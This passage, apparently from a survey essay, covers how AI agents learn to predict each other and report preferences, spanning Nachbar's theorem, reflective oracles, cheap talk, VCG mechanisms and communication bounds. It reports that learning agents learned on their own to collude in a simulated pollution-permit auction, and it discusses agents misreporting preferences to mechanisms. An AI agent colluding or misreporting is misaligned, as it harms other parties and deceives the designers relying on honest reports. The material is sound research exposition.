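The conflict arises for any ordinary limit on complexity. For example, if each agent assumes the other remembers only the last five rounds, it may need to remember more than five rounds itself to make full use of its predictions. Nachbar compares this to a situation where each player is sure it is more sophisticated than the other.

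The theorem applies to matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and games like the couple's choice between boxing and a concert, however patient the players are. It doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an impatient agent can defect regardless of what it believes. It covers the two-agent example if the agents are impatient enough, but its proof for patient agents doesn't work there. Nachbar claims only that caution alone can't guarantee success in the games the theorem covers, not that learning must fail or is even likely to fail.

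### Learning to coordinate

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong. In a coordination game, an evil twin hurts itself as well as its victim, so an optimising agent would never behave like one. Norman therefore requires only that agents be able to learn the play that results when both optimise.

That is possible in many coordination games. Suppose each agent in the two-agent example assumes that the other cooperates with a fixed but unknown probability, and cooperates if its estimate of that probability is above one half. If both start at two thirds, as if they had already seen two cooperations and one defection, both cooperate in the first round and raise their estimates to three quarters. After 97 rounds of cooperation, their estimates reach 99 per cent. Each agent does cooperate with a fixed probability,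 100 per cent, so the assumption that failed in matching pennies holds here.

If both agents had started at one third, they would have defected in every round and become just as good at predicting each other, while earning half as much.

Norman's approach doesn't work in matching pennies, because the evil twin is doing what is best for itself and agent 1 therefore can't dismiss it as irrational.

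### When agents are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs

Nachbar's theorem depends on which strategies the agents consider possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a result that holds for any prior and any way of learning from observed actions. It requires only that the agents be slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs.

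In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for small prizes. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each prize and how much they dislike paying for one, but not how the other feels.

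Suppose both are good at predicting what the other is about to do. If A were certain to show heads, B would foresee this and show tails, A would foresee that and show tails instead, and so on. At least one of them must therefore be about to randomise. But a perfectly rational player who cares only about the current round randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability $p$, this requires

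$$p\,u_B(\text{buy ice cream}) + (1-p)\,u_B(\text{eat chips}) = p\,u_B(\text{drink coke}) + (1-p)\,u_B(\text{buy milkshake}).$$

B's prediction can depend only on B's initial beliefs and what has happened so far. Each round has four possible outcomes, so after ten rounds there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories, and B can have at most that many predictions. B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly for any of those predictions is zero, however many rounds the two have played. Therefore, almost certainly, neither A nor B is indifferent, and at least one of them is predicting badly.

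The proof is harder when the players care about the future, because they might use complicated strategies that depend on each other's past moves. Foster and Young show that even these strategies don't let both players predict each other well. The game is almost zero-sum, so if both could predict well, neither could expect to gain much from the other. Both would then have to randomise for many rounds in a row. For that, a player would have to be exactly indifferent between, for example, showing heads in all of those rounds and showing tails in all of them, and the chance of this is again zero.

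The theorem applies when small random amounts are added to the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. With probability 1, at least one player's predictions never become accurate, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who knew that every prize was a dollar, and who valued money in the same simple way, could both show heads half the time and predict each other perfectly, but even the slightest uncertainty about each other's preferences is enough to prevent prediction.

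The failure may look small to an outside observer, who could predict the averages well under some learning rules because the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach those of an equilibrium. The result also depends on perfect rationality, because the players must take the better action even if it is better by only a billionth of a cent. The proof doesn't apply to a Boltzmann agent, which can randomise without being indifferent between its actions.

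### Agents whose priors include each other

A solution to the grain of truth problem needs a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Letting each agent run the other's program to predict its actions does not work, because agent 1 would be simulating agent 2 simulating agent 1, and neither program would ever finish.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, a device introduced by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano in 2015. A program can ask it whether some program $T$, which may itself use the oracle, gives the output $a$ with a probability above $p$. If $q$ is the real probability, the oracle answers

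$$\text{yes if } q > p, \qquad \text{no if } q < p, \qquad \text{either, at random, if } q = p.$$

The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that asks whether it will show heads more than half the time, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the real probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always show tails. If it were below one half, the program would always show heads. The only consistent possibility is exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time. (If a program might never finish, the oracle treats it as though the missing probability belonged to some of its possible outputs.)

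The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Although the class is infinite, its members can be put in a numbered list, so a prior can give each of them a positive probability. An agent with such a prior can use the oracle to find which action is worth more. The resulting best response is itself a program that uses the oracle, so it is already in the class, and every agent's prior includes the other agents' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. In matching pennies, agents that give very little weight to future payoffs come to play heads about half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, whose answer is random when two actions are worth the same.

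MIRI announced the first version of this solution in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom helped develop it, say that it didn't correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own version of the problem, and they now provide one.

The solution doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because it violates one part of his diversity condition. The class contains random strategies that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate. One of them takes a list of all programs and, in round $t$, uses the oracle to do the opposite of what program $t$ would do, so it differs from every deterministic strategy on the list in at least one round. Nachbar's argument about randomising therefore doesn't work here.

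Foster and Young's theorem, which needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range, doesn't apply for a different reason. Wyeth and colleagues consider only payoffs that a program can compute, and these too can be put in a list. The oracle's choices about programs that never finish can also adjust an agent's beliefs until heads and tails are worth exactly the same. The restriction on payoffs seems harmless for software, which stores numbers with limited precision, but assuming that the agents have an oracle that makes them exactly indifferent is a much bigger step.

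### What the oracle costs

No ordinary program can work as a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But the program can't determine when its guesses have settled, so an agent that has to act now can't determine whether its current guess is right.

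All the agents must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ wherever the definition allows more than one answer. Sharing one therefore coordinates the agents' beliefs before they interact, much as a common prior does. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It seems hardest to justify for agents from competing developers.

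Learning could also take a very long time. Suppose an agent gives a strategy that takes $n$ bits to describe a prior probability of $2^{-n}$. If the partner's strategy is deterministic and takes 1,000 bits, the earlier calculation allows up to about 6,600 rounds in which the agent gives the partner's next action a probability of 90 per cent or less. For a strategy that takes a billion bits, perhaps because it depends on a large neural network, the limit is about 6.6 billion rounds. An agent might predict most of a complicated partner's behaviour much sooner than in these worst cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

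### Learning the game as well

So far the agents have known which game they were playing. Wyeth and colleagues also prove a result for agents that don't know the rules, their own payoffs or even whether other agents exist. This result covers any single, endless interaction that a program could run, not just repeated games.

A purely Bayesian agent may fail here because it thinks exploring is too dangerous. In the two-agent example, an agent might never try cooperating because it believes the first attempt would be severely punished. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one possible environment at random, according to how likely it thinks each one is. It acts for a while as though that environment were real, then picks again. This makes the agent try actions that look unwise on average but would be right if one of its less likely hypotheses were true.

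With a shared oracle, the probability that each agent plays within $\epsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. The agents therefore approach an approximate Nash equilibrium without being told that they are in a game. In the two-agent example, they may still end up at mutual defection, since that is also an equilibrium.

This result is even further from preference consistency than Kalai and Lehrer's, because the agent's hypotheses are about its environment as a whole and needn't distinguish its partner from the rest of it. The agent could respond almost perfectly to a partner without representing what that partner wants.

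### Agents that also predict themselves

The agents in these results learn about everything except themselves, whereas Meulemans and colleagues study embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions too. What such an agent learns about itself can change what it expects from others. For example, if two agents run copies of the same model, each one's decision is evidence about what the other will do.

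Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational for an agent that expects its partner to choose as it does. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each agent, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 4 and being exploited 0. If an agent assigns probability $q$ to its partner making the same choice, it expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q + 4(1-q) = 4 - 3q$ from defecting, so it should cooperate if $q$ is above two thirds. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world. Causal decision theory considers only the action's effects, and recommends defection even against an exact copy, because defecting is better whatever the copy does. The case for cooperation therefore depends on a disputed theory of rational choice as well as on how similar the agents are.

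Meulemans and colleagues prove that if embedded agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent responds as well as it can given its beliefs, including those about how its choices are connected with the others'. They also define a stricter equilibrium in which agents respond to the true connections, but the convergence result is for the subjective kind. Two agents might therefore keep cooperating because each believes that if it defected, the other would too, and never find out whether that is true.

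The framework again uses reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth, along with a prior that covers every computable universe and favours those with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with this prior always starts out believing that its own behaviour carries some information about its environment. Reasoning from similarity therefore follows from a preference for simple explanations and doesn't need to be assumed separately. Neither the prior nor the oracle can be computed in practice, so no one can build these agents exactly.

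The framework may still be useful for designing real agents. Language models predict sequences that can contain both an agent's own actions and its observations, much as an embedded agent does. Meulemans and colleagues say that developers usually treat this predictive model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, but that an agent could keep using it to anticipate how others will change. The theorems don't show that a trained model would converge this way, since its training doesn't guarantee a grain of truth and it has no oracle.

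Similarity is also a better guide to how an agent reasons than to what it wants. Suppose two copies of one model bargain, one for a buyer and the other for a seller. If the buyer's copy expects the seller's copy to want a low price because it wants one itself, it is projecting. To use the similarity well, it would have to ask what it would do if it were working for the seller, which is the change of position that the identity axiom describes. It could then predict the other copy's reasoning very accurately, but it would still have to find out what the seller had asked for.

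## Getting agents to report their preferences truthfully

An agent can ask what its partner prefers, but the answer helps only if the partner has a reason to be honest. In a negotiation, the partner often has a reason to lie. For example, a seller's agent that would accept a price of 60 does better if the buyer's agent thinks it would refuse anything under 90.

### Talk without consequences

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such messages can convey when the sender's interests partly conflict with the receiver's.

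Suppose a government's agent in the earthquake case knows what share of a shipment its region needs, and the aid organisation thinks every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The aid organisation wants to send what the region needs, while the government wants 0.1 more. If the aid organisation believed every claim, the agent would add 0.1. The aid organisation would learn to subtract 0.1, the agent would exaggerate further, and eventually the aid organisation would stop believing any exact claim.

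A vaguer claim can still be credible. Suppose the agent reports only whether the need is above or below 0.3. The aid organisation sends the average need in the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A region that needs 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Regions that need less prefer 0.15, and regions that need more prefer 0.65, so the agent has no reason to lie.

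Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* that, in examples of this kind, if the sender wants $b$ more than the receiver does, each range must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. With $b = 0.1$, only two ranges fit, and once $b$ reaches 0.25 the messages convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford show more generally that messages can be more informative when preferences are more alike. But there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative.

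Talking wouldn't necessarily help the agents in the earlier two-agent example, even though both like mutual cooperation best. Each suspects the other of being an exploiter, and an exploiter would claim to prefer mutual cooperation just as an agent that really prefers it would, because both kinds of agent want their partner to cooperate.

An agent's claim about which of two things it wants more may be more credible than its claim about how much it wants each. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller knows how much a buyer would value each of two goods. The buyer would ignore a claim that both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government's agent that exaggerated every need might still be credible about whether it needed food more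 than medicine. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, because even a slight private reason to prefer selling one good could determine which good the seller says is better.

### Making honesty the best policy

The aid organisation in this example does whatever suits it after hearing the message. It could achieve more by committing in advance to a rule for how it will respond to each message. Mechanism design is the study of such rules, called mechanisms. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if it is in each agent's interest to report its preferences truthfully.

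The revelation principle narrows a designer's search through the countless possible auctions, votes and bargaining procedures. For any procedure, some incentive-compatible mechanism that just asks the agents for their preferences can produce the outcomes that the procedure produces in equilibrium. Suppose sellers' agents in some bargaining procedure always open by asking for 20 per cent more than they would accept. A mechanism could ask each agent for the lowest price it would accept, add the 20 per cent itself, and run the old procedure. An agent could gain by lying to this mechanism only if it could have gained in the old procedure by opening with a different price, which equilibrium rules out. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists independently extended it to agents that are uncertain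 about each other.

The principle implies that if honest reports can't lead to the outcome the designer wants, no other procedure can either, but it doesn't guarantee that a mechanism for producing that outcome exists.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism makes honesty pay by charging each agent for the harm its report does to the others. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for AI agents. Each agent $i$ reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every option $a$. The mechanism chooses the option $a^*$ with the highest total value and charges agent $i$

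$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*),$$

which is the difference between what the others could have had without agent $i$ and what they get.

Suppose agents A, B and C must choose between options P and Q. A prefers P by 5, B prefers P by 3, and C prefers Q by 6. P's net advantage over Q is $5 + 3 - 6 = 2$, so the mechanism chooses P.

| Agent | Value of P over Q | The others' total for P | Payment | Net result compared with Q |
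|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −3 | 3 | +2 |
| B | +3 | −1 | 1 | +2 |
| C | −6 | +8 | 0 | −6 |

Without A, the others would have chosen Q and been 3 better off, so A pays 3. B pays 1 for the same reason. C pays nothing because its report didn't change the choice.

If C claimed that it would lose 9 under P, the total for P would be −1 and the mechanism would choose Q. But A and B would lose 8 between them, so C would pay 8 for a gain of 6. A can't gain by lying either. If it claimed that P was worth 100 to it, it would still pay 3. If it claimed 2, the mechanism would choose Q, and A would lose an option that is worth 5 to it and costs 3.

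The same reasoning applies to any number of agents and options. After its payment, an honest agent $i$ is left with

$$\sum_j v_j(a^*) - \max_b \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b).$$

Agent $i$ can't affect the second term, and the mechanism maximizes the first if agent $i$ reports its true values. Reporting truthfully is therefore best whatever the others report, so the agents don't need models of one another to decide what to report.

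If the mechanism publishes the reports, it can give the agents correct partner models, at least for the options under discussion. But publication can weaken the incentive to be honest. If A is about to negotiate with C over something similar, A may not want C to learn how much A would pay.

Dishonest reporting can also be an equilibrium. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Agent 1 values the item at 0 or 2, and agent 2 values it at 1 or 3. If agent 1 always bids 0 and agent 2 always bids 3, neither can gain by changing its bids. Agent 2 then wins even when agent 1 values the item more, and the bids reveal nothing about what either agent wants.

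### Limits of truthful mechanisms

VCG needs something like money that every agent values in the same way. This puts the agents' preferences on a common scale, but the scale measures willingness to pay, so in the earthquake case VCG could favour the richer government over the one with the greater need.

Without payments, a mechanism usually can't guarantee honesty. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose among three or more options using the agents' rankings. If every option can win and the agents may have any rankings, then either one agent always gets its favourite or some agent can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose two agents vote for X and two for Y, and ties go to X. A fifth agent likes Z best and X least. If it votes for Z, X wins, so it votes for Y instead. Anyone who assumes that vote is honest will wrongly conclude that Y is its first choice.

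Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes one way around the theorem, which is to assume that agents' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie on a line and each agent likes an option less the further it is from the agent's favourite in either direction. Suppose three calendar agents want to meet at 10, 13 and 16 o'clock, and the rule chooses the middle time. The agent that wants 16 can't move the meeting later by claiming 18, and claiming 12 would make it earlier. No agent therefore gains by misreporting its favourite time. The reports don't reveal the agents' full rankings, since the agent that wants 13 might prefer 11 to 14 or the reverse.

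When payments are available, giving the collected money back to the agents can give them a reason to lie. In the VCG example, the mechanism collects 4 from A and B. If it passed the money on to C as compensation, C could gain by claiming that P would cost it 7 instead of 6. P would still win, but A and B would each pay 1 more, and C would receive the extra money. Csóka cites a theorem by Green and Laffont that no mechanism can in general choose the best option, make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others do, and also have payments that add up to zero.

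Sometimes the mechanism needs a subsidy. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and its owner values it at 6. In a version of VCG that Ng and colleagues describe, the buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10, so someone else must contribute 4. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller are uncertain about each other's values, generally no mechanism, VCG or otherwise, can produce every worthwhile trade without either using outside money or risking forcing someone to trade at a loss.

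VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If A and B both claim that P is worth 50 to them, P would win without either one's claim, so neither pays anything. They could push P through even if it cost C 20. Ng and colleagues found that learning agents can learn to collude on their own. In a simulated auction of pollution permits, two agents learned to bid zero and share out the permits, although they never communicated and saw only how many permits each held.

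An incentive to be honest doesn't help if an agent doesn't know its preferences or can't express them. An agent that acts for a user may honestly report a poor model of what the user wants. Stanford's chapter gives the example of a smart pantry that sees someone eat crisps whenever crisps are available and concludes that the person prefers them to healthier food, when the person may only be eating them out of habit.

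Even an agent that knows its preferences may have too many to list. A deal with ten issues and five choices on each has almost ten million possible outcomes. If the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, the agent can describe its preferences with 50 numbers, but often the values do depend on each other. For example, a delivery slot may be worthless unless the agent also gets a truck.

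### Agents that act over time

In a longer task, an agent's reports also affect what it will get and pay later. Ng and colleagues describe a protocol in which every agent reports at each step how much it values each combination of the agents' actions. VCG then chooses the combination and sets the payments.

An agent can manipulate this protocol if agents report only the rewards they expect to receive. In an example from Ng and colleagues, a factory can make one unit of a perishable product now and one at the next step. Agents 1 and 2 are already waiting. Agent 1 values a unit at 100 and agent 2 values one at 80. Agent 3 values one at 60 but will arrive only in time for the second unit. Agents 1 and 2 will each get a unit, but whichever goes second will have to pay 60 for keeping agent 3 from getting it. If the agents report only the value of the units they expect to get, agent 2 can get the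 first unit for free by claiming that going first is worth 81 to it.

To prevent this, Ng and colleagues have the agents subtract the payments they expect to make later from the values they report. Agent 2 then reports 80 for going first and 20 for going second, while agent 1 reports 100 and 40. Whichever agent goes first now also pays 60, so the lie no longer helps.

But agent 2 has to predict what agent 3 will report to work out what it will pay at the second step. VCG made partner models unnecessary for a single decision, but the agents need them again when they make decisions over time. They must also be consistent about whether they subtract expected payments from their reports. Suppose two agents value a treasure at 100 and 90, and only one can enter the tunnel that leads to it. If the first subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second subtracts nothing and reports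 90, the mechanism sends the second agent, even though the first values the treasure more.

Ng and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is an agent's best strategy in this protocol if all the other agents are honest too. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single decision. The proof also assumes that the agents fully understand the environment. In practice, they would have to learn how it works and how the others' preferences and strategies determine the payments.

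Other researchers have the mechanism do the learning. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to find a version of VCG for a seller that starts with no knowledge of the problem. To set an agent's price, the seller must estimate what the best policy would be if that agent were absent, a situation it never observes. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) extends this approach to auctions that continue indefinitely. Until the seller's estimates are accurate, its prices may be wrong, which would make the incentive to be honest only approximate.

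Repetition gives agents more chances to collude. In an example from *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2021), two agents vote in every round on a proposal that is worth either 1,000 or −1 to each of them, and the mechanism pays each agent whatever value the other reports. An agent that falsely reports 1,000 loses at most 2 and gives the other about 1,000. Each can therefore keep lying as long as the other does, without any explicit agreement.

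The guaranteed utility mechanism is designed to prevent collusion while keeping payments balanced. It processes the agents' reports one at a time. If a report raises another agent's expected utility, that agent pays the gain to the reporting agent, which likewise compensates other agents for any losses its report causes. Csóka illustrates this with three agents deciding whether to carry out a project worth 10 or −6 to each of them with equal probability. They carry it out if the total value is positive, so each agent's expected utility is 3 at the start.

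If agent 1 reports −6, the expected payoff of each other agent falls from 3 to 2.5, so agent 1 pays 0.5 to each of them. If agent 2 then reports −6, the project does not go ahead. Agent 1's expected payoff rises from −1.5 to 0, so agent 1 pays 1.5 to agent 2. Agent 3's expected payoff falls from 2.5 to 0, so agent 2 pays 2.5 to agent 3.

With these payments, an honest agent gets 3 on average over its own possible values, whatever the others report. The three agents together can't expect more than 9, so two colluding agents can't expect more than the 6 they would get between them by being honest.

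That guarantee depends on the probabilities being right. If the first two agents report 10 and −6, agent 3 ends up with 10 if its own value is 10 and −4 if its value is −6, for an average of 3 when the two values are equally likely. If its value were really −6 four times out of five, the average would be −1.2.

The VCG mechanism extends to agents that act over time, and Ng and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning. Standard VCG leaves each agent to estimate its own values, but in this setting the mechanism must also estimate every agent's values unless everyone already understands the environment. It therefore needs something like a partner model of every agent to reward them for honest reports. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) has the agents report their initial types, which removes the need to know the probabilities of those types in advance. It guarantees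 each agent a level of utility if that agent is honest, but doesn't predict that all of them will be.

Some designs assume that each agent has access to the others' utilities. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) describes agents that take one another's utility functions into account when their interests conflict. In one example, two cars reach a bottleneck that only one can enter. Going first is worth 1 to either car, while waiting is worth 0.9 to car A and 0.8 to car B, which would wait longer because A is slower. The algorithm multiplies the two cars' utilities for each outcome and chooses the larger product, so A waits (1 × 0.9 is more than 1 × 0.8).

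The cars run the same algorithm on the same utilities, so they reach the same answer. If A wrongly put B's utility for waiting at 0.95, it would conclude that B should wait. B would still expect A to wait, so they would crash. Kampik and colleagues suggest that agents could learn each other's utilities by inverse reinforcement learning, but leave this to future work.

### How much agents would have to communicate

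Even honest agents may need to communicate too much to reach agreement. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much $N$ agents must communicate to agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective gives each of $D$ possible states a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information about which state they are in, and they tell each other what score they expect. They agree when, with probability greater than $1 - \delta$, any two agents' expected scores for every objective are within $\epsilon$ of each other.

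If one of the objectives is how much a particular agent values each state, agreement would bring the other agents' models close to that agent's own view. The other agents could still rank two states wrongly if their values were less than $\epsilon$ apart.

A common prior makes agreement much easier. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, cites a result by Scott Aaronson that two agents with a common prior need at most on the order of $1/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ messages for one objective, however many states there are. Without a common prior, Nayebi proves that an upper limit on the order of

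$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\epsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages is enough.

Nayebi also proves that in some cases, with $M$ objectives, $N$ agents and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, no method can succeed with fewer than on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\epsilon)$ bits. This minimum grows in proportion to $M$ because each objective may need its own discussion, and to $N^2$ because every pair of agents has to agree. Halving the permitted error takes about one more bit for each objective and pair, which accounts for the logarithm.

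The number of states enters the minimum for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a common prior and no single bit changes their beliefs too abruptly. They then need at least on the order of

$$MN^2\left(D\nu + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

bits in the worst case, where $\nu$ measures how far apart their priors are. Agents without a common prior may disagree about the probability of every state, so they may have to settle their differences state by state. A task described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one described by 30 has about a billion.

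These results assume perfect reasoners. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper limit on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose tolerances, the limit is a number with about 19 trillion digits. That figure is for one method, which also makes the agents' conversation hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that real agents would need nearly that many steps.

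The minimums are also worst-case figures, and many tasks may have a structure that makes agreement easier. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small number of objectives and concentrating on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous. The VCG example avoided most of this communication because each agent had to report only one number about one decision. However, Nayebi assumes that all agents are honest and notes that strategic misreporting could only make agreement harder.

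### Inspecting an agent instead of asking it

Unlike people, software agents can let others examine their code. This could turn cheap talk into what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but can't lie.

Agents can have reason to disclose verifiable information even if nobody requires them to. If governments could prove how much aid their regions needed, the one with the greatest need would do so. The aid organisation would then assume that any government that stayed silent needed less, which would give the next neediest a reason to disclose, and so on. But this works only if the aid organisation knows that the governments could have provided proof. An AI agent may be unable to provide proof, whatever its preferences, because its developer refuses to show its code for commercial reasons.

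An inspection would first have to establish that the agent runs the code being inspected and that nobody will change it before the agent acts. It would also have to cover the agent's instructions, since two copies of the same model can bargain for opposite sides if they have different instructions.

The hardest part would be to find the preferences in the code. A simple program may contain an explicit utility function and choose the option with the highest utility, so an inspector could read off its ranking. A neural network has no part labelled as a utility function, and the reward function in its training code is not a reliable substitute. Running the network on many inputs would show how it behaves, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits more than one combination of preferences and rationality. The inspector would need evidence about how the network reaches its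 decisions, and a reason to think that the same process would operate in untested situations.

Full disclosure can also hurt the agent that discloses. If a buyer's agent can see that the seller's agent would accept 60, it has no reason to offer more. A neutral inspector could instead confirm a single claim and keep the rest private. In the two-agent example, the inspector could correct each agent's model of the other by confirming to both together that each prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone.

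## Acting on a model that may be wrong

Sometimes an agent must act even though it cannot work out what its partner wants or trust what the partner tells it. The expected loss from a mistake depends on the payoffs as well as on how likely the mistake is, so the agent has a reason to keep several possible models of its partner, each with a probability, instead of acting as though the most likely one were true.

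### Weighing the possibilities

In the two-agent example, an agent that thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $p$ expects a payoff of $1 + 3p$ from cooperating and $2 + p$ from defecting, so it should cooperate if $p$ is above one half. The threshold is one half because both mistakes reduce the payoff by the same amount. Cooperating with a defector yields 1 instead of 2, and defecting against a cooperator yields 3 instead of 4. An agent that acted on its best guess would therefore make the same choice here as one that weighed the probabilities.

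That changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose cooperating alone gave an agent −7. The expected value of cooperating would then be $11p - 7$, which is more than the $2 + p$ expected from defecting only if $p$ is above 0.9. An agent that was 60 per cent sure of its partner would expect −0.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, but if it treated its best guess as certain, it would cooperate.

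A partner may also prefer mutual cooperation and still not cooperate. With the original payoffs, a partner with this preference will defect unless it thinks agent 1 is more likely than not to cooperate. Suppose agent 1 is 80 per cent sure that agent 2 has this preference, and 60 per cent sure that, if it does, it will trust agent 1 enough to cooperate. Then $p$ is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, which is below one half, so agent 1 defects.

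Agent 2's trust depends in turn on what it thinks agent 1 expects, and so on. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) studies players who don't know how much the other cares about future payoffs, and finds that full cooperation requires an infinite list of conditions like these. Players with almost complete information may or may not cooperate nearly as much as fully informed players, depending on how "almost complete" is defined. A public event can satisfy the whole list at once, since everyone who sees it also sees that the others have seen it, so an inspector who vouches for two agents should tell them both together.

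Without such an event, a few exploiters can make cooperation impossible for everyone. Suppose agents differ in how sure they must be that their partner will cooperate before they cooperate themselves, and everyone knows that these thresholds range evenly from 10 to 110 per cent. The tenth of agents with thresholds above 100 per cent will never cooperate. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then at most 90 per cent, so agents with thresholds between 90 and 100 per cent defect too. That lowers the chance to 80 per cent, so the next tenth also defect, and the process continues until nobody cooperates.

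Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, find the same thing in a game where almost every player would most like neither side to arm. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the game's only equilibrium. They call this a multiplier effect in an earlier working paper. The effect depends on how agents' thresholds for cooperating are distributed. If a tenth of agents were exploiters and all the others needed to be only 50 per cent sure that their counterpart would cooperate, the others could go on cooperating.

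Baliga and Sjöström also find that if players who always want to arm are rare enough, cheap talk makes possible an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens.

### A limit on the loss

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, derive an upper limit on the harm mistakes can cause in a related setting. Several people, called principals, each leave every decision to their own AI agent, and the agents play a game with one another. The result concerns how well agents serve their principals, not how well they understand each other. The limit uses four measures, each with a maximum of 1.

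| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | How similar an agent's utility function is to its principal's, after rescaling. It is 1 if the two rank all gambles alike and 0 if they rank them in opposite orders. |
| Individual capability (IC) | How close an agent comes to its best response, on a scale from the worst response available to the best. |
| Collective alignment (CA) | How close the agents' utility functions are to the group's average. It is 1 if they all have the same preferences. |
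| Collective capability (CC) | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable average payoff the agents close by working together. |

The bound is simplest if each agent's utilities are on the same scale as its principal's. With $n$ principals, it is then

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w} \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}_i\,(1 - IA_i) \;+\; (w_0 - w_\epsilon) \;+\; (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0).$$

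The left side is the principals' average loss compared with the best they could have had. The first term on the right is the loss from agents having the wrong objectives, where $\hat{m}_i$ measures the strength of principal $i$'s preferences and $K$ depends on the measure of distance between utility functions. The next term is the loss from individual mistakes, where $w_0$ is the agents' average payoff in their worst equilibrium and $w_\epsilon$ is the lowest average that their mistakes could lead to. The last term is the loss from failing to cooperate, where $w_\star$ is the agents' best achievable average. Collective alignment limits a separate quantity, the gap between the best achievable average and what the principals would get if they could all have their favourite outcomes at once.

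Suppose each agent in the earlier example serves a principal with the same payoffs as its own, and both agents defect because each misreads the other. Each agent has its principal's objective and responds as well as it can to the other's defection, so the first two terms are zero. The agents are at their worst equilibrium, so CC is 0 and the last term is $4 - 2 = 2$, which is exactly what each principal loses. The bound has no term for wrong partner models, so the loss they cause appears as a lack of collective capability.

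The alignment measure carries over to agents that model each other, because it could compare a partner model with the partner's real utility function. The first term of the bound does not carry over, because a misaligned agent pursues the wrong utility function, whereas an agent with a wrong partner model pursues its own and is wrong about what its partner will pursue. As the earlier examples showed, a tiny error in a partner model can rule out cooperation altogether, while a larger one may do no harm.

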